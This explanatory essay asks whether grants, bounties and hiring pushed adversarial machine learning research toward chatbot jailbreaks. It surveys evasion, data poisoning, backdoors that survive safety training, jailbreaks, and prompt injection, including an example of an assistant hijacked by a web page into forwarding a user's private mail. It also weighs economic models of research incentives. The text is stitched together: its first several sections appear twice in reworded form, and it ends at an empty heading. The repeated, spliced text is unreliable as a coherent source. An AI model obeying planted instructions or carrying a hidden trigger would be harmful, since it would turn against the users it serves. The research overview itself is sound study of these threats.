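# Did funding and hiring distort research priorities in adversarial machine learning?

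## The claim and how it could be tested

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning systems and defenses against them. Spammers were trying to get past automatic mail filters decades ago, but for years most of the research concerned image classifiers, programs that assign a picture one of a fixed set of labels. After 2022 much of the field turned to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Much of this work concerned jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse.

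One explanation for the turn toward jailbreaks is that grants, bounties, access to company models and the prospect of a job drew researchers away from older problems, such as tampering with training data and mathematical guarantees of robustness. A competing explanation is that millions of people began to use language models, and researchers responded to the danger. The attacks need describing first, because they differ in what an attacker must control, and so in what a researcher must pay for to study them.

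### Five kinds of attack

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a reference taxonomy of the field. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks partly by what the attacker wants and partly by what the attacker can access: the training data, the input, the model itself, outside material that the model reads, or only the ability to query it.

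Evasion is the oldest of the five in practice. The attacker changes an input so that a trained classifier gets it wrong, as when stickers on a stop sign make a car's vision system take it for a speed limit sign. The attacker needs control over only the input, not the training process. An attacker who also knows the model's inner workings (a "white-box" attacker) can search for such a change far more efficiently than one who can only submit inputs and see the outputs (a "black-box" attacker).

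In data poisoning, an attacker alters training data so that the trained model misbehaves. A spammer might get mislabeled messages into the mail a filter learns from, so that the filter lets his advertising through. The attacker needs access to only part of the training data. Developers of language models collect text from a huge range of websites, so whoever controls some of those sites controls some of the data without dealing with the developer.

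A backdoor is hidden behavior in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a chatbot might refuse dangerous requests from everyone except a person who types a particular phrase. Poisoning is a common way to install a backdoor, but the attacker must also be able to present the trigger later. Vassilev and colleagues note that, among attacks on classifiers and other predictive systems, backdoors are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later input. A supplier can also plant a backdoor in a ready-made model, and researchers have found backdoors that survive both further training by the customer and additional safety training.

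The attacker in a jailbreak is the user, who needs only an account. ChatGPT refuses when asked for help building a bomb, and a jailbreak is a way of phrasing the request, or of surrounding it with other text, that gets an answer.

In prompt injection, the user is the victim. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarize a web page, but the page's owner has hidden an instruction in it to forward the reader's private mail, and the assistant forwards the mail. The attacker has to control some material that the model will read. Vassilev and colleagues call this *indirect* prompt injection and use "prompt injection" more broadly. The attack works because a language model receives its instructions and the text it is asked to process through the same channel.

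A graduate student can study jailbreaks with little more than a chatbot account. To study backdoors rigorously, the same student would have to train a model from scratch, with and without the poisoned data. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that a single training run for a leading language model can cost millions of dollars. That difference in cost would push researchers toward jailbreaks even if sponsors had no preference among topics, so anyone who argues that sponsors pushed them there has to separate the effect of funding from the effect of cost.

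### The turn after 2022

For most of the decade before 2022, the field's standard exercise was narrow. An attacker could change the brightness of each pixel in an image by at most 8 steps on a scale that runs to 255, and researchers checked whether the classifier changed its answer. Everyone could agree on what counted as an attack and how to score a defense. Because the limit was explicit, researchers could also aim for certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no attack within a stated limit changes a model's output. The exercise still remained largely unsolved.

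The research was also remote from practice. In July 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, centers at Georgetown and Stanford gathered researchers, security staff, lawyers and officials to discuss attacks on AI systems. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the discussion. Most known attacks had taken place in research settings, though there was some evidence of real hackers exploiting deep learning systems, and nobody had a full picture of the weaknesses of systems in use. The participants suspected that attacks would become common wherever defeating a model brought clear financial gain or gave a state a strategic advantage. They also wanted public research funding to give more weight to AI security, so a call for funding came before the turn to language models.

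By early 2025, Rando and colleagues described the field as having moved from asking whether a small change to an input flips a label to asking whether any input can make a model produce something harmful. "Harmful" has no formal definition, there is no agreed limit on the attacker, and a second language model often decides whether the attack worked. Researchers report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. The government taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues reflects the same change. It lists three attacker goals for predictive systems (disrupting the system, making it err, and extracting private information) and adds a fourth for generative systems, getting around the owner's restrictions on use.

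Researchers changed both the kind of model they attack and the kind of attack they study, and the two changes are easy to confuse. Rando and colleagues discuss poisoning, backdoors and prompt injection as problems of language models alongside jailbreaks, so a researcher could switch to language models without changing the kind of attack they study. The complaint about money is mostly about the change in attacks, and only counts of papers by topic can show how large that change was.

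### The charge and the reply

The strongest version of the charge starts from how well universal jailbreaks suit sponsors. A universal jailbreak is a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across many or all forbidden requests. A sponsor can state the goal in a sentence, check a claimed success quickly and pay on delivery. OpenAI offers rewards on these terms. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Doubles Bounty Reward To $50,000 In Safety Push*, in July 2026 it raised its top reward for a universal jailbreak of its models' biological safeguards and made its limited challenge a permanent program. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported in October that the security company Gray Swan had put up $300,000 in prize money for tactics that jailbreak models from leading AI companies.

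Jailbreaks are also convenient to publish, because a paper can name a famous product and report a success rate. That rate usually measures developer-defined harm, meaning output that counts as harmful because a model developer's policy forbids it. The companies that fund the work, grant access to the models and hire the graduates would then also be defining the problem. There is no such obvious commercial demand for theorems about certified robustness. On this view, the field ends up knowing many ways to make a chatbot break its developer's rules and too little about whether someone has tampered with its training.

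The published critics do not claim that funding and hiring distorted research priorities. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, comes nearest, but the incentives he blames are the rewards for novelty, laxer standards for testing attacks, publication habits and how much it takes to build defenses. Rando and colleagues blame the difficulty of the problems. Neither paper names grants or hiring. The bounty evidence also has a problem, because researchers who enter OpenAI's biological program must sign a non-disclosure agreement. If that covers their results, the best-paid jailbreaks never become papers.

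The reply is that researchers turned to jailbreaks and prompt injection because of deployed risk, the harm that attackers cause, or could soon cause, through systems in actual use. *Motivating the rules of the game for adversarial example research*, a summary of a 2018 paper by Gilmer and colleagues, quotes their verdict that papers on defending image classifiers had mostly considered "abstract, toy games" with no connection to a specific security concern. People now use language models in search engines, programming tools and chatbots, and developers have connected them to company databases, web browsers and command lines. Rando and colleagues describe a version of this argument as an alternative to their own position, in which the problems look messier because researchers have at last taken on "*real* security challenges rather than toy academic problems". On this view, funders who pay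 for work on systems that millions of people use are doing their job well.

Some of the money does look like this. OpenAI's public safety bounty pays for cases in which text planted by an attacker hijacks an agent, a model that carries out tasks through software tools, provided the attack works at least half of the time. The program excludes jailbreaks, as well as content policy violations that have no safety or abuse impact, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026). OpenAI therefore runs one program that fits the charge and another that fits the reply, so either side can find support by citing only one of them.

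In the government taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues write that predictive systems still dominated industrial applications of AI as of March 2025. This makes it harder to argue that researchers simply followed deployment, because classifiers should then have kept more of their attention. A defender of the turn away from classifiers can answer that the number of applications is a poor measure of what attackers stand to gain from each one. That seems logically right to me, but the defense then depends on records of actual attacks.

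## The claim and how it could be tested

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning systems and defenses against them. Spammers were trying to evade automatic mail filters decades ago, but for years most of the research concerned image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of labels. After 2022 much of the field turned to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A large part of this work has been on jailbreaks, inputs that get a language model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse.

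One explanation for the shift toward jailbreaks is that grants, bounties, access to company models and the prospect of a job drew researchers away from older problems, such as tampering with training data and mathematical guarantees of robustness. The competing explanation is that millions of people began to use language models, and researchers responded to the danger this created. The attacks need describing first because they differ in what an attacker must control, and therefore in what a researcher must pay for to study them.

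### Five kinds of attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the 2025 edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's reference taxonomy of the field. It sorts attacks partly by what the attacker wants and partly by what the attacker can access, which may be the training data, the input, the model itself, outside material that the model reads, or only a channel for sending the model questions.

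In an evasion attack, someone changes an input so that a trained classifier mislabels it. For example, stickers on a stop sign can make a car's vision system classify it as a speed limit sign. The attacker needs control over the input but not the training process. A "white-box" attacker, who knows the model's inner workings, can mount stronger attacks than a "black-box" attacker, who can only submit inputs and see the outputs.

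Data poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker alters training data so that the trained model misbehaves. For example, a spammer might get mislabeled messages into a spam filter's training data so that the filter later lets his advertising through. An attacker needs to reach only part of the training data. Developers of language models collect text from a huge range of websites, so anyone who controls some of those sites controls some of the data without dealing with the developer.

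A backdoor is hidden behavior in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a chatbot might refuse dangerous requests from everyone except a person who types a particular phrase. Attackers often install backdoors by poisoning the training data, and they must then be able to present the trigger to the model. Vassilev and colleagues note that, among attacks on classifiers and other predictive systems, backdoors are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later input. A supplier of a ready-made model can also plant a backdoor, and researchers have found backdoors that survive both further training by the customer and additional safety training.

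A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse, such as asking ChatGPT for help building a bomb. The attacker is the user, who needs no access beyond an account.

With prompt injection the user becomes the victim, because instructions hidden in material the model reads turn it against the user's wishes. Someone asks an assistant to summarize a web page, the page's owner has hidden an order in it to forward the reader's private mail, and the assistant does so. The attacker has to control something that the model will read. (Vassilev and colleagues call this *indirect* prompt injection and use the shorter term more broadly.)

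A graduate student can study jailbreaks with a chatbot account and some time. Studying backdoors rigorously requires training models from scratch, with and without the poisoned data, and a single training run for a leading language model can cost millions of dollars, as *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out. This difference in cost would push researchers toward jailbreaks even if sponsors had no preference among topics, so any argument that sponsors influenced the choice has to separate their influence from the effect of cost.

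### The turn after 2022

For most of the decade before 2022, the field's standard exercise was to test whether an image classifier changed its answer when an attacker could move each pixel's value by at most 8 steps on a scale that runs to 255. The exercise was narrow, but everyone could agree on what counted as an attack and how to score a defense. Because the limit was explicit, researchers could also aim for certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no attack within a stated limit changes a model's output. Even so, the exercise remained largely unsolved.

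The field was also remote from practice. In July 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, research centers at Georgetown and Stanford gathered academics, security staff, lawyers and officials to discuss attacks on AI systems. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) summarizes the discussion. Most known attacks had taken place in research settings, though there was some evidence that real hackers had exploited deep learning systems, and nobody had a full picture of the weaknesses of systems in use. The participants suspected that attacks would be most common where defeating a model brought clear financial gain or gave a state a strategic advantage. They also wanted public research programs to put more weight on AI security, so a call for funding came before the field turned to language models.

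By early 2025, Rando and colleagues described the shift as having already happened. Researchers had gone from asking whether a small alteration flips a label to asking whether any input can make a model produce something harmful. "Harmful" has no formal definition, the attacker works under no agreed limit, and a second language model often decides whether the attack worked. Researchers report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in a test that a judge counts as successful. The government taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues reflects the same change. It lists three attacker goals for predictive systems, which are disrupting the system, making it err, and extracting private information. For generative systems it adds a fourth, getting around the owner's restrictions on use.

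Researchers changed both the kind of model they attack and the kind of attack they study, and these changes are easy to confuse. Rando and colleagues discuss poisoning, backdoors and prompt injection as problems of language models alongside jailbreaks, so a researcher could switch to language models without changing the kind of attack they study. The complaint about money is mostly about the choice of attack, and only counts of papers by topic can show how much that choice changed.

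### The charge and the reply

The strongest version of the charge starts from how well a universal jailbreak suits a sponsor. A universal jailbreak is one method that defeats a model's safeguards across many or all forbidden requests. A sponsor can state that goal in a sentence and pay on delivery. OpenAI, for example, raised its top reward for a universal jailbreak of its models' biological safeguards in July 2026 and made a limited challenge permanent, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Doubles Bounty Reward To $50,000 In Safety Push*. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported in October that the company had put up $300,000 in prize money for tactics that jailbreak models from leading AI companies.

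Jailbreaks are also convenient to write papers about, because they involve a famous product and give a percentage to report. That percentage often measures developer-defined harm, meaning output that counts as harmful because a model developer's policy forbids it. The companies that fund the work, grant access to the models and hire the graduates would then also be defining the problem. A theorem about certified robustness has no such obvious funder or employer. On this view, the field ends up with many ways to make a chatbot break its developer's rules and too little knowledge of how to tell whether someone has tampered with its training.

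Two prominent critiques of the field do not name grants or hiring as causes. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) comes closer because it blames incentives, but the ones it lists are rewards for novelty, laxer standards for testing attacks, publication habits and the cost of building defenses. Rando and colleagues blame the difficulty of the problems. The bounty evidence may also be incomplete, because researchers who enter OpenAI's biological program must sign a non-disclosure agreement. If that agreement covers their results, some of the best-paid jailbreaks will never become papers.

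The reply is that researchers turned to jailbreaks and prompt injection because of deployed risk, the harm that attackers cause, or could soon cause, through systems in use. *Motivating the rules of the game for adversarial example research*, a summary of a 2018 paper by Gilmer and colleagues, quotes their verdict that papers on defending against altered inputs had mostly considered "abstract, toy games" with no connection to a specific security concern. Language models changed this, because people now use them in search engines, programming tools and chatbots, and developers have connected them to company databases, web browsers and command lines. Among the alternatives to their own position, Rando and colleagues include a version of this argument, in which the problems look messier because researchers have at last taken on "*real* security challenges rather than toy academic problems".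 If so, funders who pay for work on systems that millions of people use are doing their job well.

Some of the money does look like this. OpenAI's public safety bounty covers cases in which text planted by an attacker hijacks an agent, a model that carries out tasks through software tools, if the attack works at least half of the time. The program excludes jailbreaks and content policy violations with no safety or abuse impact, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026). OpenAI therefore runs one program that fits the criticism and another that fits the reply to it.

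Vassilev and colleagues write in the government taxonomy that, as of March 2025, predictive systems still dominated industrial applications of AI. This is awkward for the reply, because if researchers simply followed deployment, one might expect classifiers to have kept more of their attention. A defender of the turn can fairly answer that a count of applications reveals little about what attackers stand to gain from each one, but the reply then depends on records of actual attacks.

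### Three conditions for distortion

The reply comes in two versions, and they deny different things. In one, researchers would have moved to language models without any extra money. In the other, money did move them, and a good thing too. To keep these apart it helps to define distortion strictly, as a shift in research that incentives caused and that leaves the field worse off, by a stated measure, than it would otherwise have been. The charge then needs three things to be true:

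1. Research output shifted.
2. Funding or hiring caused the shift.
3. The result is worse than the likely alternative, by a stated measure.

A shift in a field's output does little to settle whether funding and hiring distorted its priorities. Suppose, as an invented example, that a field publishes 100 papers in a year, of which 60 concern evasion, 25 poisoning and 15 certified robustness. Five years later it publishes 400: 240 on jailbreaks, 60 on evasion, 60 on poisoning and 40 on certified robustness. Output has plainly shifted, with poisoning falling from 25 to 15 percent of the total and certified robustness from 15 to 10 percent.

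Suppose also that a popular chatbot came out in between, and that groups without outside funding took up jailbreaks at the same time and in the same proportion as groups with grants. Then funding explains little of the shift. Suppose finally that the people who wrote the 240 jailbreak papers came from other fields and would otherwise have worked on something unrelated. Without jailbreaks there would still have been about 60 papers on poisoning, more than twice as many as before, so jailbreaks took no work away from poisoning. If former poisoning researchers wrote the jailbreak papers instead, the same 400 papers could reflect a real loss of poisoning research.

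Each kind of evidence therefore bears on some of the conditions and is nearly silent on the others.

| Evidence | What it bears on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of papers by topic | Whether output shifted | Why it shifted, and whether anyone is worse off |
| Grant calls, bounty terms, job advertisements | Cause: what sponsors asked for, and when | Whether researchers would have moved anyway |
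| Acknowledgements in papers | Cause: who paid | Whether the payment decided the topic |
| Comparisons of funded and unfunded groups | Cause, most directly | Whether the shift did harm |
| Researchers' own accounts | Cause: the reasons they give | Pressures they do not notice or mention |
| Incident records and surveys | Whether the result is worse, measured by deployed risk | Attacks that are rare so far or go unreported |
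| Experiments and theory on neglected attacks | Whether the result is worse: what neglect would cost | Whether neglect occurred |

Acknowledgements are the easiest of these to overread. *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (2026), a study of automated jailbreaking, credits a research program of the Canadian AI Safety Institute, with money from the Canadian government, and thanks a national computing body for the machines. This shows that a public AI safety program paid for jailbreak research, but not whether the program asked for it or the researchers chose the topic first and then found a sponsor. It would help to know whether the project began before the funding, and what the program's other grantees study.

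The third condition is even harder to test because it needs a measure and a baseline. Rando and colleagues accept two good reasons for research in this field: finding weaknesses in real systems, and advancing scientific understanding. A working attack on a popular chatbot may do well on the first and poorly on the second, while a proof about small changes to images often does the reverse. The baseline has to be what researchers would probably have done without the money, not what a critic would have wanted them to do. If Gilmer and colleagues were right about the years when the field focused on images, the work done without the money would probably have included many more toy problems.

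Zhang's argument runs into the same difficulty. Zhang counted more attack papers than defense papers, but concedes that an attack-heavy literature may be appropriate while researchers are still identifying the threats, and that companies may use defenses they never publish. Zhang replies to the first point that the gap persisted and even widened as the field grew, whereas a gap caused by early exploration should have narrowed. This is some evidence against a temporary imbalance, but it does not show what the literature would have looked like under other incentives.

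Research on data poisoning can be cited as evidence both for and against neglect. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) reports that attacks on a language model's initial training succeed with around 250 poisoned examples even as models and datasets grow. Developers therefore cannot rely on more data to dilute the poison, and neglecting the subject would be harmful. The same paper calls data poisoning "extensively studied", but warns that filters meant to remove poisoned data encourage attackers to craft examples the filters will miss. A subject can attract many papers and still lack a dependable defense, so a critic who judges neglect by the number of papers will disagree with one who judges it by the protection available.

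## How incentives can move a research field

Researchers can crowd into an easy topic without anyone paying them to. Economists have studied this herding and estimated how much money it takes to move scientists between subjects. Most of that work concerns medicine, so how much of it applies to adversarial machine learning depends on how similar the two fields are.

### The streetlight effect

The streetlight (or lamppost) effect is the habit of searching where results are easy to see rather than where they matter most. The name comes from a joke, retold by an ethnographer in The New Republic's *Big Data's Streetlight Effect*, about a drunk who looks for his wallet under a streetlight because the light is better there, though he dropped it somewhere else. Khurana (2023), in *Streetlight Effects*, treats the effect as a psychological bias. Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024), in *The Streetlight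 Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, argue that rational people can fall into it too when each looks after their own results.

In their model, a group of players chooses among several projects over two periods. Each project has a low, medium or high value, and the players know the odds of each value but not which project has which. At the end of the first period, everyone sees what the chosen projects were worth. A player who tries something new therefore takes the risk alone, while the whole group gets the information. Several players can pick the same project and each gets its full value, roughly as several laboratories can all publish on the same gene.

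The paper gives a numerical example in which this goes wrong. There are five players and five projects, and each project is worth 0 with probability 0.7, 6 with probability 0.1 and 15 with probability 0.2, which averages 3.6. If the players know nothing more, each tries a different project in the first period, and they all move to the best one in the second. Each player can expect about 14.6 in total, and the group finds a project worth 15 about two times in three.

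Now suppose everyone learns at the start that one project is worth 6. A player who explores anyway gives up 2.4 in the first period for a 0.2 chance of finding something worth 9 more in the second, and that chance is worth 1.8 to the player. So every player takes the 6 in both periods and ends up with 12, and nobody finds the project worth 15. A discovery would also have helped the other four players, but the player deciding whether to explore does not receive their gains.

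Hoelzemann and colleagues then had 180 people, recruited from a student pool, play a version of this game online, with gems hidden behind five mountains. Over 720 rounds, they varied what the groups knew at the start. Groups that saw the location of a medium-value gem earned about 5 percent less than groups that saw nothing, and were 56 percent less likely to find the most valuable gem. Showing groups a low-value gem made no significant difference, while showing them a high-value one raised earnings by 44.5 percentage points, measured as a share of the most a group could have earned.

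Their evidence from real science comes from papers that linked genes to diseases between 1980 and 2019. In 1982, a study found a moderate link between one gene and Tangier disease, which causes extremely low HDL cholesterol. Researchers concentrated on that gene and didn't find the one responsible until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, a disorder of the colon, found only weak leads, so researchers searched more widely and found the responsible gene by 1991. Across the whole sample, diseases with a moderate lead by 2000 were 16 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough afterward than diseases with only weak leads, and breakthroughs came about 2.8 years later.

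Diseases with middling leads might be harder, so the authors looked for a source of early leads unrelated to the disease. Scientists can study a human gene more cheaply when mice carry a version of it, and such genes appear in papers 2.6 years earlier than others. Whether the genes that a disease shares with mice are middling candidates is close to luck. The effect remained when the authors used only this variation. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and some of its figures vary. A simpler comparison in the body gives 11 points and 1.7 years, and the number of diseases is 3,864 in the introduction but 5,519 in the data section.

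This account involves no sponsor. The first well-known jailbreaks of ChatGPT could have been the middling project, a visible success that made another jailbreak paper a safer choice than an untried study of poisoning. The field could then have narrowed without any bounties or grants. But calling jailbreaks middling assumes the answer to the question in dispute, since a defender of the turn to jailbreaks would say they were the valuable gem.

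The streetlight effect also weakens with competition. It disappeared when only one player could profit from a given mountain, and there was no significant change in breakthroughs among the diseases with the most investigators. Jailbreaking has attracted many researchers, so the streetlight explanation works only if those who publish another jailbreak still get most of the credit that the first researchers got. They may, since Hoelzemann and colleagues cite an estimate that follow-on scientific projects receive about 79 percent as many citations as similar projects that came first.

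### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money it takes to get scientists who apply for grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of biomedical research, to change topics. Scientists propose the subject of many NIH grants, but the agency also sets aside money for topics it chooses, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumors in children, and issues calls for applications. Myers looked at which scientists applied to these calls, how much money was on offer, and how close each call was to the scientist's earlier papers. If a scientist passes up a large sum because the topic is slightly unfamiliar, that suggests it would take even more money to get them to switch.

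*Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019), a summary for general readers, reports that a scientist would want roughly $4 million in expected funding to change their work by 30 percent. The calls offered only $2 million to $3 million each. In the appendix to the 2020 article, Myers equates a one-standard-deviation change of topic with a fourfold increase in expected NIH funding, and illustrates how small such a change is. For a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, it is roughly the difference between testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys next and testing one against the monkey relative of HIV.

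Money mattered much less than familiarity. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of closeness to a topic affected applications about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile. The grants did change what the winners worked on, though. Myers found that they published more, and closer to the requested topic, than applicants whose proposals were just as good but who lost because of unrelated budget limits. The difference faded after four to five years.

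Scientists may ask so much to move partly because moving hurts their work. Hill, Yin and colleagues found a "pivot penalty" across 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million US patents (Nature Asia, 2025), in which the impact of new research falls steeply the further researchers move from their earlier work. Nature Asia also describes a case that resembles the arrival of ChatGPT. Many scientists turned to COVID-19 during the pandemic, and their papers generally had a high impact because demand for information was high, but the impact was markedly lower for those whose earlier work was further from the topic.

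OpenAI doubled its top reward for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards to $50,000 in July 2026, but that still looks too small to change an established laboratory's direction when compared with the $4 million figure from medicine. The comparison is rough, because a bounty is personal income and a grant mostly pays for staff and equipment. The price of changing direction in medicine is also high for reasons that do not apply to jailbreaks. Myers notes that single pieces of laboratory equipment routinely cost more than $100,000, and jailbreak researchers need nothing comparable. Someone who has spent years searching for small changes that fool an image classifier has also probably learned a good deal that helps in attacking a chatbot.

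Myers also measured change against a scientist's earlier publications, so his estimates describe scientists who have already published. A new doctoral student has no earlier work to move away from. Money could therefore change a field's direction fairly cheaply by influencing who enters it and what they first work on, even if it barely changes what professors study. Neither Myers nor Hill and colleagues estimated how much it would cost to influence a student's choice of first topic.

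### Freedom and direction

It is not necessarily wrong for sponsors to steer researchers. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, model the choice between giving scientists freedom and directing their work. They assume that scientists like to choose their own work and will accept lower pay to do so. In the model, a university promises them this freedom, while a company pays more and can put everyone on the task with the highest economic payoff.

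Suppose a university lets a scientist choose how to work, while a company can direct the scientist to take a practical approach. Let V be the value of completing the current stage of a line of research, and let p be the chance of completing it with the practical approach. Let *a* be the chance that the scientist likes that approach, R the wage available in another occupation, and z the extra pay that would make up for doing disliked work. The university pays R and can expect *a* × p × V, because the scientist does the practical work only when it appeals. The company can expect p × V but has to pay R + (1 − *a*) × z. After wages, the company's expected value minus the university's is (1 − *a*) × (p × V − z), so directing the scientist is better exactly when the expected value of completing the stage, p × V, is greater than z, the value the scientist places on freedom.

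Early research tends to suit universities better than companies. Aghion and colleagues imagine a drug that will be worth $10 billion if ten stages all succeed. At the last stage, wages hardly matter compared with having everyone work on the task. At the first stage, there may be only a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through the other nine, so success is worth about $10 million. The difference between paying a company scientist $200,000 a year and an academic $100,000 then matters.

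They add a case that is closer to the complaint about jailbreaks. A firm owns an idea that could lead to an applied project two stages from a payoff or a basic project five stages away. The basic project may be more valuable at academic wages but lose money at company wages. In that case, the firm assigns all its scientists to the applied project. Academics who followed their own interests would make some progress on both.

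Testing a chatbot for jailbreaks before its release is a late-stage task in this sense, while developing a theory of certified robustness for language models is an early-stage one. Under the model, it therefore makes sense for a company to pay its own staff to look for jailbreaks. The worry is that university researchers could take on the same task, leaving nobody to do the basic work that companies drop. Academic freedom also has a drawback in the model, since academics may spend their time on puzzles with no economic value. Gilmer and colleagues made much the same complaint about the "toy games" researchers studied when the field focused on images.

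### Five pressures toward jailbreaks

Several features of jailbreak research could attract people, and some would do so without a sponsor. The easiest to document is the low cost of experiments. *Choose Your Weapon* (Togelius and Yannakakis, 2023), an opinion article for AI academics who cannot match company budgets, compares a hypothetical $50,000 of rented computing with the few hundred thousand dollars spent on a single experiment in which an agent learned to play Minecraft. One strategy it suggests is to take models that others have released and keep finding ways to break them. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. It found that, after 2012, large technology firms and elite universities published more at AI conferences than it estimated they otherwise would have, while lower-ranked universities published less.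 It attributes the gap partly to access to computing power. The study did not look at adversarial machine learning separately, but a group that cannot afford to train models has an obvious reason to attack finished ones.

A visible score also helps a topic attract researchers. Bhattacharya and Packalen argue that scientists might pursue riskier projects if evaluators also measured novelty, which implies that researchers respond to what evaluators measure. A jailbreak paper can report an attack success rate and compare it with the previous paper's. It is harder to show that a backdoor defense works, because a test that finds no backdoor may only mean that the tester never tried the right trigger.

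The fame of a target can also influence what researchers study. Togelius and Yannakakis complain that people take a real car on a road more seriously than a toy car, even when the technical challenge is the same, so work on the toy gets less media exposure and perhaps less funding. In adversarial machine learning, a small model that a student has trained and poisoned is like the toy car when compared with ChatGPT. But fame is hard to separate from deployed risk, since products are often famous because many people use them, which is also why their flaws matter.

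Job prospects favor work that can be published quickly. Togelius and Yannakakis point out that doctoral students must graduate within a few years and need several first-author papers to get a job. A large project occupies a team for months or years, and only one member can be first author. A jailbreak study fits this schedule much better than a poisoning study that requires repeated training runs. Large firms also recruit researchers directly. Ahmed and Wahed cite a count of 180 faculty members whom such firms hired from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. That count does not break down the recruits by research topic, so it cannot show whether firms favored people who study particular kinds of attack.

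A sponsor's influence is therefore hard to separate from any of the five pressures, not just the cost of experiments. Myers's results also suggest that a sponsor's money would mainly influence people already close to the subject.

### An invented example with 100 researchers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a field has 100 researchers who work on either jailbreaks or poisoning. Research by n people is worth 10√n to society if they work on jailbreaks and 8√n if they work on poisoning. Four times as many people on a topic produce only twice as much value because the first arrivals take the best problems. The total value is highest when an extra person would add the same amount to either topic. This happens with about 61 people on jailbreaks and 39 on poisoning, for a total of 128.1.

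Now suppose that bounties and jobs raise the private reward for jailbreak research to 16√n, shared equally among the n people who do it, while poisoning still pays 8√n. Researchers switch topics until nobody can gain by moving, which happens when 16/√n for jailbreaks equals 8/√n for poisoning. That puts 80 people on jailbreaks and 20 on poisoning. About half of the poisoning researchers have left, but the total value to society falls only about 2 percent, to 125.2, because the 19 people who moved still do useful work and, near the best split, a person adds about the same value on either topic.

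The loss is larger if society has misjudged which threat is more serious. Suppose that poisoning is the more serious problem, so that jailbreak research is worth 8√n and poisoning research 10√n. The same 80 to 20 split then produces 116.3, about 9 percent less than the 128.1 that the best split would have produced.

| True value of jailbreak and poisoning research | Best split | Value at best split | Value at 61 to 39 | Value at 80 to 20 |
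|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10√n and 8√n | 61 to 39 | 128.1 | 128.1 | 125.2 |
| 8√n and 10√n | 39 to 61 | 128.1 | 124.9 | 116.3 |
| 16√n and 8√n | 80 to 20 | 178.9 | 174.9 | 178.9 |

The last row shows the case where the funders were right and jailbreaks really are worth 16√n. In that case the money has moved the field to the best split, and staying at 61 to 39 would have been about 2 percent worse. People who agree on who moved and why could still disagree about whether the result was a distortion, because that depends on how they value the two threats as well as on the size of the shift.

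The losses are small partly because of the square root. If poisoning research needed at least 25 people to produce anything, perhaps because smaller groups could not afford to train models, the 80 to 20 split would be worth only 89.4 with the original values, a loss of 30 percent. The example also fixes the number of researchers at 100, so it leaves out the effect of money that brings new people into the field.

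### When following the money is efficient

Researchers can have good reason to follow funding, because funders sometimes know the risks better than academics do. A company that runs a chatbot can see how people attack it and which attacks succeed, which a university researcher mostly cannot. When the company offers money for one kind of attack, it shares some of this knowledge, and researchers who respond are using it sensibly. In the gem experiment, groups did far better when they learned where the most valuable gem was. Myers also found a benefit that has little to do with information. More productive scientists pursue targeted grants, which may more than offset the extra cost of targeted research. But in an earlier draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), he judged the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research to be about the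 same.

Funders can also direct researchers away from the problems that are easiest to study. NIH staff told Myers that they use targeted calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the agency had no active grants. A funder who did this in adversarial machine learning would fund the research that the five pressures leave out.

The argument fails when the funder's losses differ from everyone else's. A developer suffers directly when a screenshot of its chatbot giving forbidden advice spreads online, so it has good reason to pay to prevent this. If a poisoned dataset corrupts models at many companies, each bears only part of the damage and has little reason to pay for research that protects the others. The developer might fully understand both threats and still spend too much on jailbreak research.

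It also fails when the funder has information about only some of the threats. Jailbreak attempts show up in a company's records of what users typed. A backdoor has no visible effect until someone uses the trigger, and the company may not recognize it even then. A funder who sets priorities by counting known incidents will therefore underfund research on attacks that are hard to detect. Without that research, detection doesn't improve, so the incident counts stay low and the funder's choice appears justified.

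## What adversarial machine learning researchers say went wrong

Researchers in the field would be well placed to notice if sponsors had pulled it toward jailbreaks. Several have criticized the field sharply in public, but they mostly blame hard problems, expensive experiments and a habit of chasing scores. Some of the criticism is older than the turn to language models, and money that arrived later can't have caused a fault that already existed in 2022.

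### Complaints from before the turn

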